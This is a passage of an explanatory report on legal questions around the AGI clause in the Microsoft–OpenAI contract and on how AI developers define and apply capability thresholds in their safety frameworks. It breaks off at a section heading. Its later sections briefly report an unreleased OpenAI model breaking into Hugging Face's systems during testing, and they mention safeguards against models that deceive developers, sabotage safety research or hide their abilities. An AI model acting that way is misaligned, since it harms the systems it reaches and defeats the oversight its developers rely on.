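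Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) listed 26 claims, and his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) listed 21. The jury heard only two: that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. Neither claim required anyone to decide whether a model was AGI.

No court in Elon Musk's litigation against OpenAI decided what AGI means or whether OpenAI had built it. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They answered questions only about the three-year limitations period. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. She also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

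Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The judge had warned that he might struggle on appeal, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer. A successful appeal would revive the dispute about a charity's money but not the one about GPT-4.

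### Whether the clause is too indefinite to enforce

If OpenAI's board had declared AGI under the 2019 contract, Microsoft could have gone to court to keep its licence, and would have had a much better right to sue than Musk. It might have started by arguing that the definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" is too indefinite to enforce.

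American courts generally refuse to enforce a term if it is too vague for them to tell whether someone has broken it or to choose a remedy. The architect's promise of a "fair share" of his profits was unenforceable for this reason. If a judge struck out only the AGI exclusion on this ground, Microsoft's licence would cover AGI too.

OpenAI would probably have won a dispute over whether the definition was too vague to enforce. Courts are reluctant to find a term too indefinite once the parties have acted on the agreement for years, and Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. The definition also clearly excludes a chess program and clearly includes a machine that does every job better than any living person, and the parties had reportedly named someone to decide the cases in between. Similarly, a promise to pay whatever an appraiser decides a building is worth is definite enough to be enforceable,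 even though nobody knows the figure at signing.

Judges have also applied words as loose as "material". In *IBP v. Tyson* (2001), the meat company Tyson tried to get out of buying the beef producer IBP for $30 a share after IBP's quarterly earnings fell 64 percent from a year earlier. Leo Strine, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery who was applying New York law, reasoned that a long-term buyer should care about a company's earning power over years, not months. He admitted he was torn, but ordered Tyson to complete the purchase.

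In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), the same court let the German healthcare company Fresenius out of a $4.3 billion deal to buy Akorn, a maker of generic drugs. Akorn's revenue had fallen 25 percent in a year, its operating profit had turned into a loss, and there was no sign of a recovery. The judge, Travis Laster, also found that problems with Akorn's test data had reduced the company's value by about $900 million, or 21 percent of the price. No Delaware court had previously let a buyer withdraw because of a material adverse effect.

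Neither judge set a threshold that would settle every future case. Laster even gave "material" both of its usual meanings within one contract, so it took much less to break a promise to comply with the law "in all material respects" than to trigger the clause on material adverse effects.

A judge could treat AGI similarly by asking what the exclusion was for. That is easier in mergers, where everyone agrees that a buyer wants the target to make money. OpenAI wanted to keep AGI out of commercial hands, while Microsoft wanted to sell as much as it could before the exclusion took effect. Those purposes explain why the contract had a cutoff but are little help in deciding where it falls. Merger judges also have years of audited accounts, and nobody keeps comparable records of how well machines do people's jobs.

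### What the words mean

A judge would normally start with how a reasonable outsider would have understood the words when the contract was signed. The phrase "most economically valuable work" is grammatically ambiguous. It could mean more than half of all work that has economic value, or the work that is most valuable, such as surgery and running large companies. The first reading is more natural, because the second would usually need "the" before "most".

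The judge would then have to decide what to count. Imagine an economy in which desk work makes up 40 percent of all tasks and earns 60 percent of all wages. A new system does all of this desk work better than the average worker, but outperforms experts only in jobs that earn two-thirds of desk wages. It can't do any physical work or look after anyone. Whether it is AGI depends on the yardstick:

| What the judge counts | Share at which the system wins | More than half? |
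|---|---|---|
| All tasks, against average workers | 40% | No |
| All wages, against average workers | 60% | Yes |
| All wages, against experts | 40% | No |
| Desk wages only, against experts | 67% | Yes |

"Economically valuable" seems to mean that work should be measured in wages or other monetary terms rather than by counting tasks. The definition has no exception for physical work, and most people would count plumbing as work, so Microsoft could reasonably insist on including it. OpenAI could reply that the contract was about software and that neither company was thinking of robots that do plumbing. Microsoft has the better argument on the wording alone.

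The word "humans" is harder to interpret. The average human can't perform surgery, so a system could outperform the average human at it and still be a terrible surgeon. The comparison must be with people who do the job for a living, but that could mean an ordinary surgeon or one of the best. OpenAI's 2019 announcement refers to mastering fields to the level of a world expert, which suggests one of the best.

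The parties could also argue about whether a system must already be doing the work or only be able to do it. "Outperforms" is in the present tense, which might suggest actual use. The reported 2023 condition referred to the "ability" to generate profits, and judges often assume that parties who use different words mean different things. But the present tense can also describe ability, as when someone says that a parked car "does 150 miles an hour". In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", so its lawyers seem to have read "outperforms" as referring to ability.

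If only actual use counted, the definition might not be met until years after the technology was capable of the work, because hospitals and courts would be slow to let a machine take over. The parties could count ability instead, but they would then have to rely on tests, which would bring the usual benchmark disputes over setups and pass marks.

The number of systems matters too. OpenAI might sell a product that passes each request to whichever of several models handles it best. Customers would probably think of the product as one system, and a judge could give some weight to how people in the industry use the word "system". But if OpenAI sold the same models separately and no customer used them together, "a system" would describe them poorly.

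Timing creates a stranger problem. When a machine can do a job cheaply, the price of that job tends to fall. Suppose an economy produces work worth 100, and a new system outperforms people at work worth 60. It would be AGI on the day of its release. If competition then cut the price of that work by 90 percent, it would be worth only 6, while the other work was still worth 40. The system's share would be

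6 / (6 + 40) = 13 percent.

By this measure, the system would have stopped being AGI because its success lowered the price of the work it did. A judge could avoid that result by valuing work at the prices people paid before the system existed, but the definition doesn't specify a date.

### Evidence from outside the contract

How much a court would look beyond the contract depends partly on which state's law applies. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) quotes the definition from the 2019 contract but doesn't identify its governing law. Delaware law is a reasonable guess, since OpenAI set up its partnership there, but the law of Washington State, where Microsoft is based, or California, where OpenAI is based, could also apply.

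Delaware and New York judges usually consider evidence from outside the contract only if they find its wording ambiguous. California judges are more willing to look at that evidence first, in case it reveals an ambiguity that isn't obvious from the wording. In any of these states, the readings in the table might differ enough for a judge to admit outside evidence.

Microsoft and OpenAI would then search their files for drafts and emails about the definition. Messages from 2019 would matter most, because the judge would want to know what the parties meant when they signed. If an OpenAI lawyer had told Microsoft that AGI would have to handle physical work, for example, OpenAI could hardly argue the opposite later. An opinion that an executive never shared with the other side would count for much less.

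The companies' conduct would also be evidence. OpenAI let Microsoft build products on GPT-4 without objecting that the model was AGI, which suggests that neither company thought the definition covered it. Altman's remark in late 2025 that "we built AGI" came too late to show what anyone meant in 2019, but Microsoft might have struggled to explain it away at a trial about whether AGI existed.

Courts sometimes read unclear wording against the party that wrote it. The definition came from OpenAI's Charter, so this rule might help Microsoft. But judges tend to use it as a last resort, and they are less inclined to apply it when the other side is a large company with its own lawyers.

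All this evidence settles ambiguity better than vagueness. An email could prove that both companies meant wages rather than tasks. It is much less likely to show whether they would have counted a system as AGI if it did 51 percent of paid work very well but needed a person to check it every hour.

### Who has to prove it

If the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses, as the buyer of the low-grade chicken did. In merger cases, Delaware judges usually put the burden on the party trying to escape its obligations. When the chemical company Hexion tried to abandon its purchase of a rival, Huntsman, in 2008, the court held that this rule applied whichever side had sued.

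By that reasoning, OpenAI would have to prove that its system was AGI, because it would be trying to stop supplying Microsoft. But OpenAI could instead describe the contract as a licence to pre-AGI technology, and argue that Microsoft, as the company claiming rights under the licence, should have to prove that the technology fell within it. The two descriptions have the same commercial effect but could put the burden of proof on different companies.

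If the contract made the board's decision binding, Microsoft would probably bear the burden of proof either way. The difficulty of meeting that burden would depend on the kind of mistake Microsoft alleged.

### The board's decision and good faith

The closest guide is probably a Delaware case. Jason Terrell, a former director of the biotech company Kiromic, claimed options to buy just over a million of its shares. Kiromic replied that he had signed most of them away and had only 14,285 left. Their contract sent disputes over its interpretation to a committee of Kiromic's board, whose decision would be "final and binding". The committee decided for Kiromic without giving reasons, and the trial court dismissed Terrell's case without reviewing that decision.

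The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. In *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (2023), Justice Traynor explained that the committee was entitled to decide first, but a court had to decide the legal questions afresh. Kiromic's lawyer had conceded that, on his view, a court could do nothing even if the committee had ignored clear Delaware law. Traynor objected that this would let a conflicted committee favour its own company, even in bad faith, without consequences.

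OpenAI's board would have been in a similar position, because it would have been interpreting its own company's contract with another company. A judge who followed *Terrell* would not defer to the board on whether "work" includes plumbing or whether "most" refers to wages. Microsoft would therefore have a much better chance of overturning a declaration of AGI that relied on a strained reading of the contract than one that relied on a doubtful test result.

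Courts defer more to a decision-maker's findings of fact, largely because the parties chose someone with knowledge that judges lack. Traynor discusses an earlier case about retirement homes, in which the parties were bound by an appraiser's valuation unless one of them had acted in bad faith or tainted it, for example by giving the appraiser false information. OpenAI's board could claim the same deference if its members understood the technology. Musk's complaint that the new directors lacked expertise would have helped Microsoft more than it helped him.

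The board would also have to act in good faith. Delaware law implies this duty in every contract. In a passage Traynor quotes, a party with discretion over whether a condition has occurred "must use good faith in making that determination". The duty rules out dishonest, arbitrary or unreasonable decisions, although a contract can give the decision-maker more or less freedom.

Suppose OpenAI's board had declared AGI in the summer of 2025 on the basis of a coding agent, and Microsoft had found messages from directors who didn't believe the agent was AGI but wanted a better deal on the restructuring. Those messages would be strong evidence of bad faith. If the directors had sincerely believed they were protecting the public, Microsoft would have had a weaker case, even if the declaration also helped OpenAI in the talks. Most boards would have both motives, and their lawyers would advise them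 to record only their concern for the public.

### What good faith doesn't add

Good faith is less useful for adding a duty that the contract left out. According to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Makes Earnouts Less Risky for Buyers* (2026), Johnson & Johnson bought the surgical robot maker Auris Health in 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash, plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots reached ten regulatory and sales milestones. The contract required Johnson & Johnson to make commercially reasonable efforts to reach them. Auris's former shareholders sued when the payments didn't come, and in *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024), the Court of Chancery awarded them more than $1 billion.

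The milestones were far more precise than "AGI". Each regulatory milestone required a specific type of clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, known as 510(k). But after the sale, the regulator decided that Auris's new robot couldn't use this route. The trial judge, Lori Will, held that good faith required Johnson & Johnson to pursue another route for the first milestone. On 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the contract named only one route and the parties could have provided for others.

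The same court upheld most of the award. It agreed that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise to make commercially reasonable efforts and had fraudulently induced Auris to sign (Potter Anderson, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*). About $300 million of the original award related to the first milestone (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*). The final judgment was about $811 million, according to the shareholders' lawyers, Selendy Gay (2026).

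The shareholders therefore won most of their money under a vague promise of effort, but lost some of it because the court wouldn't add terms to a precise milestone. This matters if OpenAI builds AGI and would rather not declare it. Under the October 2025 terms, for instance, Microsoft might have wanted a declaration because it would lift the limits on computing power for its own AGI research. If the contract required OpenAI to make reasonable efforts to assess its models, Microsoft could have sued if it didn't. If the contract had no such term, the Auris decision suggests that a Delaware judge would be reluctant to add one that the two companies could easily have written themselves.

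### Experts and arbitrators

The October 2025 agreement took the final decision away from OpenAI by sending any declaration to an independent expert panel. What a panel like that can decide depends on whether its members act as experts or as arbitrators. In Delaware these are different jobs:

| | Expert determination | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Usual question | A specific factual issue in the expert's field | All the legal and factual issues in the dispute |
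| Procedure | Fairly informal, and experts may use their own knowledge | Closer to a trial, with each side presenting its case |
| Power to award damages | Usually none | Usually yes |
| Court review | Limited for facts, afresh for legal questions | Very limited |

US courts have distinguished expert appraisers from arbitrators since at least 1910. That year the Supreme Court upheld a valuation of Omaha's waterworks even though the appraisers had examined the water company's books without anyone from the city present. This would have been misconduct for an arbitrator, but the appraisers were engineers whom the parties had chosen to investigate in their own way.

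*Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC* (Laster, 2018) shows how much can depend on whether a contract appoints an expert or an arbitrator. After a merger worth about $1.56 billion, the buyer and seller disagreed about how to treat $40 million of tax deductions. The buyer owed the seller about $600,000 under its own treatment, but about $16 million under the seller's. The contract sent such disputes to the accounting firm Ernst & Young as "an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator". The seller wanted to show the accountants early term sheets that supported its position, and argued that they could decide for themselves what to consider.

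An arbitrator could have considered evidence from outside the contract. Laster ruled that Ernst & Young, as an expert, could not, because a court decides the limits of an expert's job and this contract barred such evidence. If Microsoft and OpenAI had used similar wording, their panel might never have seen the 2019 emails.

In a more recent case, a Delaware court refused to let an accountant decide what a definition meant. The software company 1WorldSync owed Webata, the seller of a business, a payment based on recurring revenue. Webata argued that the contract's broad definition of that revenue covered income from add-ons and from products that start out free, which 1WorldSync had left out. 1WorldSync called this a question of calculation, which the contract gave to accountants. The judge disagreed and kept the dispute in court, according to Mondaq's *Calculation or Interpretation*.

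A dispute over AGI would probably divide the same way. Experts can test the factual question of whether a model prepares a company's tax return better than an accountant, but whether tax returns and plumbing both count as "economically valuable work" depends on how the contract is interpreted. Unless the agreement gave both questions to the panel, a court might have to interpret the definition before the experts started, or review their interpretation afterward.

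Parties can avoid this by choosing arbitration, though they may let the arbitrator decide more than they intended. After the Swedish company Stillfront bought the game developer Kixeye, the accounting firm BDO decided that Stillfront owed Kixeye's former owners no further payment, and that there was too little evidence that Stillfront had acted in bad faith. The former owners argued that an accountant should not decide such questions. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the contract provided for arbitration and that the arbitration covered their claims, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Breach Claims Covered by ADR Provision*.

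The choice of law matters here too. Laster cites a survey that found only 24 states still distinguished experts from arbitrators and 22 had stopped. In one of those 22 states, a panel of computer scientists might have the final word on a legal question because the contract's drafters called them "experts" and assumed a judge would correct their mistakes.

### What the October 2025 announcement left out

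In its announcement, OpenAI described the panel only as "independent" and made up of experts. It did not specify who would choose the members, how closely they would review OpenAI's answer, or whether they would be experts or arbitrators in the legal sense. Nor did it specify whether a court could review their decision or which state's law would apply. The full contract may cover all of this.

The announcement does not specify how many experts would be on the panel or how they would vote. With billions of dollars at stake, the voting rule could matter as much as the definition of AGI. If each of three experts independently had a 60 percent chance of agreeing that a system is AGI, the panel would declare it AGI about 65 percent of the time under majority rule, but only about 22 percent of the time if the vote had to be unanimous.

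Microsoft and OpenAI would also need to know what happens after a refusal. If OpenAI could declare AGI again whenever it released a new model, it could keep trying until a panel made a mistake in its favour. With a 10 percent chance of a wrong approval each time, the chance of at least one in five attempts is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent.

That assumes the mistakes are unrelated, but they might be related if the same experts sat on every panel. A waiting period of a year between declarations would reduce the danger, but it could force OpenAI to keep paying after it had built AGI.

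The experts would also need weeks or months with the system, and perhaps with internal versions that OpenAI didn't want Microsoft to see. They could hardly judge whether a model does most jobs better than people from a demonstration that OpenAI had arranged. Microsoft would want a chance to point out tasks at which the system failed. Expert determination doesn't guarantee either company a hearing, so the contract would have to provide one.

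OpenAI would presumably have kept sharing its revenue while the panel worked, because under the announced terms only verification ended the payments. At the estimated 2025 rate of $4 billion a year, each month of testing would have cost OpenAI about $330 million. If the panel agreed that the system had been AGI from the start, OpenAI might have asked for that money back. The announcement doesn't mention refunds, and after the Auris decision OpenAI could not count on a Delaware judge to add a refund term.

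## Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

If OpenAI had declared AGI under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would have had billions of dollars at stake and the lawyers to contest the declaration. No comparable party is involved when a developer decides whether its own model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the text afterwards. It also bears the cost of any delay if it decides that the model has reached the threshold.

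Elements shared by these frameworks include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the right safeguards are ready, and an intention to update the policy over time, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A developer could escape the commitment to halt by updating its policy, which requires only its own approval, whereas changing a contract would require the other side's agreement.

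### Three definitions of automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that does AI research. Such a system could help build a better successor, which could then do the same, and dangerous abilities might arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

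Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, so their effective scale grows ninefold. Two years of that progress in one year would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is closer to Anthropic's, with one level for models that markedly accelerate AI progress and another for models that can fully automate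 a research team.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace that meets the threshold | Double | Five times, for several months | Substantially faster, for example double |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
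| What follows | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports | Safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model | Tighter security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Room for exceptions | Stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones | Safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |

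An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI's pace test comes too late. At five times the normal pace, seven months of work would produce 35 months of progress, so almost three years' worth could accumulate before anyone had to act. The critique also objects that OpenAI never defined a "generational" improvement or "several months". It points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report for which no outside evaluator tested the model.

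All three companies make allowances for their competitors. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" its stricter recommendations "unilaterally". It does promise to delay development where necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a good case for its own safety. Both conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a leading model in November 2026, so neither could easily show that it was far ahead.

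OpenAI's exception attracted attention as soon as it appeared, in reports such as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). To use the exception, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

### Anthropic's threshold through nine versions

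Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years, and its changelog makes the revisions unusually easy to follow:

| Version | What it did to the threshold for automated research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Had none, though it had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without help |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development |
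| 2.1, March 2025 | Split it into two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the entry-level threshold |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Specified that "doubling" referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Specified that progress must actually double, and not merely be double what it would have been without AI |

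The other three versions left this threshold alone.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had the strongest consequence for inadequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

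From October 2024, Anthropic required an "affirmative case" that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model was far enough from the thresholds or if stronger safeguards were already in place.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its framework, which no longer included that threshold.

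Anthropic kept much of the duty that went with the threshold, although the timing of the change looks bad. Previously, if a model could do entry-level research, Anthropic had to explain how it was controlling the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. Under version 3, Anthropic must discuss that risk in reports every three to six months, and it published one for Opus 4.6 even though it thought the model fell short of the old threshold. The remaining research threshold is far higher than the old one, because replacing the entire research staff is much harder than replacing a junior researcher. In version 3.4, Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds".

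The April revision clarified what Anthropic meant in version 3.0 by compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling the productivity of its researchers. Anthropic specified that the pace of progress itself must double, which is harder to achieve because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. Anthropic said on its website that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. The changelog describes the revisions as mostly clarifications but mentions "some substantive changes".

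Suppose the fastest progress anyone had achieved without much help from AI was 10 units a year. A chip shortage would then cut unaided progress to 6, but AI tools raise it to 12. Progress is now twice what it would have been without AI, but only 1.2 times the old record. In July, Anthropic changed its threshold so that this case would not meet it, because the slowdown and the help from AI might keep offsetting each other. Anthropic wants to detect the point at which AI starts improving itself ever faster, and says this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

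That is a reasonable aim, but someone worried about human control might set the threshold elsewhere. In the example, AI accounts for half of all progress, so people may already be losing track of how their newest models were developed.

Anthropic clarified the threshold in both April and July, each time choosing the reading that was harder to meet. It loosened the consequences of meeting the threshold much more, replacing a promise to pause with plans and public goals. Its main reason was that pausing alone might only hand the lead to developers with weaker protections. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, it also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. The risk of pausing alone supports a weaker promise to pause, but ambiguity is only a reason to define the thresholds better or to have a more independent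 judge of whether they have been met.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models on 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research, with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

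According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean growth of about 76 times in a year instead of 81. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, the true figure would have a 44 percent chance of being above 2. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Deciding this also requires judging what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue.

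On 9 November Anthropic wrote in its report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told American securities regulators, in a revised filing for its planned share sale, that the company had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Both statements could be true because the definition includes the word "expect".

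A forecast has an advantage over a measurement because test scores can show that research has sped up only after it has done so. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had missed such an acceleration before. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what it was based on, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

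He also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The company gave the news in a document for investors, whom it can't legally mislead about anything important to the business. Securities law may therefore have done more than the safety policy to prompt a clear answer, although some investors would have welcomed hearing that Anthropic expected its research to accelerate.

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The policy instead calls for ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of AI development that AI systems can search for threats, and better testing of Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the original filing that the company would not slow down unless its rivals did too.

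The weaker consequence may have made Anthropic more candid. If crossing the threshold had meant an indefinite pause, the company would have had a strong reason to conclude that 1.97 fell short of the threshold of 2.

Anthropic must get a full external review if the public version of a risk report omits important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model. This requirement depends on Anthropic's own judgment, because a model is highly capable only if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. The November decision concerned future models, so, read literally, it might not require a review of any current model. Anthropic can still arrange reviews voluntarily, as it did with METR, and the trust that helps oversee the company can demand one.

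### What California's law punishes

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gave these promises some legal force when it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they define and assess their thresholds, and then follow it. The law also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but private citizens can't sue.

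SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for a framework. A developer that promises outside testing of every model can break the law by skipping a test, while one that promises "appropriate" testing can probably skip it legally. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

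The fines alone are too small to explain much. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public finding that it had broken a safety law would probably hurt it much more than a fine. Vague wording also has a drawback for the company, because customers, employees and journalists can read the framework.

SB 53 lets developers amend a framework as long as they publish the new version with their reasons. This gives companies an incentive to change the text before departing from it. It also leaves a public record each time a company weakens its commitments, which the old voluntary system did not guarantee.

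Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their voluntary policies from their legal obligations. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for extreme harms such as threats to human existence. The company handles California's definition, which starts at about 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and included practices "that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

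A policy written around one state's definitions would be hard to use elsewhere, so companies have good reason to keep their voluntary policies separate from the frameworks required by law. But a company may then be able to break an ambitious promise in its voluntary policy without violating its required framework. Its defense would be weaker if it had misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risks, because California also prohibits that.

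New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has much the same structure and creates much the same incentive. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard was vague too, but a developer could not have weakened it by rewriting its own policy. Lawmakers dropped the ban in later amendments.

The EU's code of practice does more to discourage vagueness. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign must define their risk levels in measurable terms and share their frameworks with the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue under the Act. Developers still propose the levels themselves, so a threshold could be measurable but too high.

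### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of California's law came within weeks and concerned an unclear condition. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires certain safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

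The disagreement was about whether a high rating in cybersecurity was enough to require those safeguards:

| | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When are the safeguards necessary? | When a model is High in cybersecurity | When it is High in cybersecurity "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex qualify? | Yes | No, because it lacked that autonomy |

Long-range autonomy means the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

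*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, interpreted the passage long before anyone had a stake in this model. It listed these safeguards as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability in models that OpenAI used widely inside the company. It did not mention autonomy as a further condition, which supports the Midas Project's reading. But it qualified its interpretation with "probably", which suggests that the wording was unclear even then.

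OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. In its report on *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the cybersecurity safeguards anyway. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and concluded that the model was not autonomous enough to require the extra safeguards. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the dispute over wording might not have mattered.

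The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI's position would have been stronger if it had amended the framework in January. Because it announced its interpretation together with the product that benefited from it, OpenAI could appear to have chosen that interpretation to justify the release, whether or not it had.

California's attorney general did not rule on either reading. The office told Nolan it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" and would not confirm or deny an investigation. If the case had reached court, a judge would have had to interpret a written condition, as judges often do. But the usual evidence would have been one-sided. No other party had negotiated the text, so there would be no emails in which a second company explained what it thought OpenAI had promised.

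### OpenAI's models reach "Critical"

Six months later, in August 2026, OpenAI applied a much stricter standard to itself when it announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", but the 2025 commentary noted that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. The company had to work out what crossing the threshold required when its model might already have crossed it.

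OpenAI does not always interpret its limits in its own favour. It paused about two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also introduced monitoring that uses about 20 percent more computing power, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

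But OpenAI acted when it was already under unusual pressure. During testing, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had underestimated that model's abilities and so had not been monitoring it. The Financial Times also reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing such risks. OpenAI denied this, saying the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

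OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching the critical thresholds. The old text was so incomplete that leaving it alone would have been worse than revising it, though a sceptic could object to a company rewriting its limits just as it reaches them. Outsiders can judge the revision by whether it makes the company's duties stricter or looser.

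The changes since then rely less on capability thresholds. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release. It had also stopped giving models in frontier training live internet access and built a system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

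It is much easier to tell whether employees have started using a model than whether the model is "Critical". A disagreement between OpenAI and its critics over a definition therefore can't by itself prevent a review at each stage, though OpenAI still decides whether the model passes.

### Whether to fix the tests in advance

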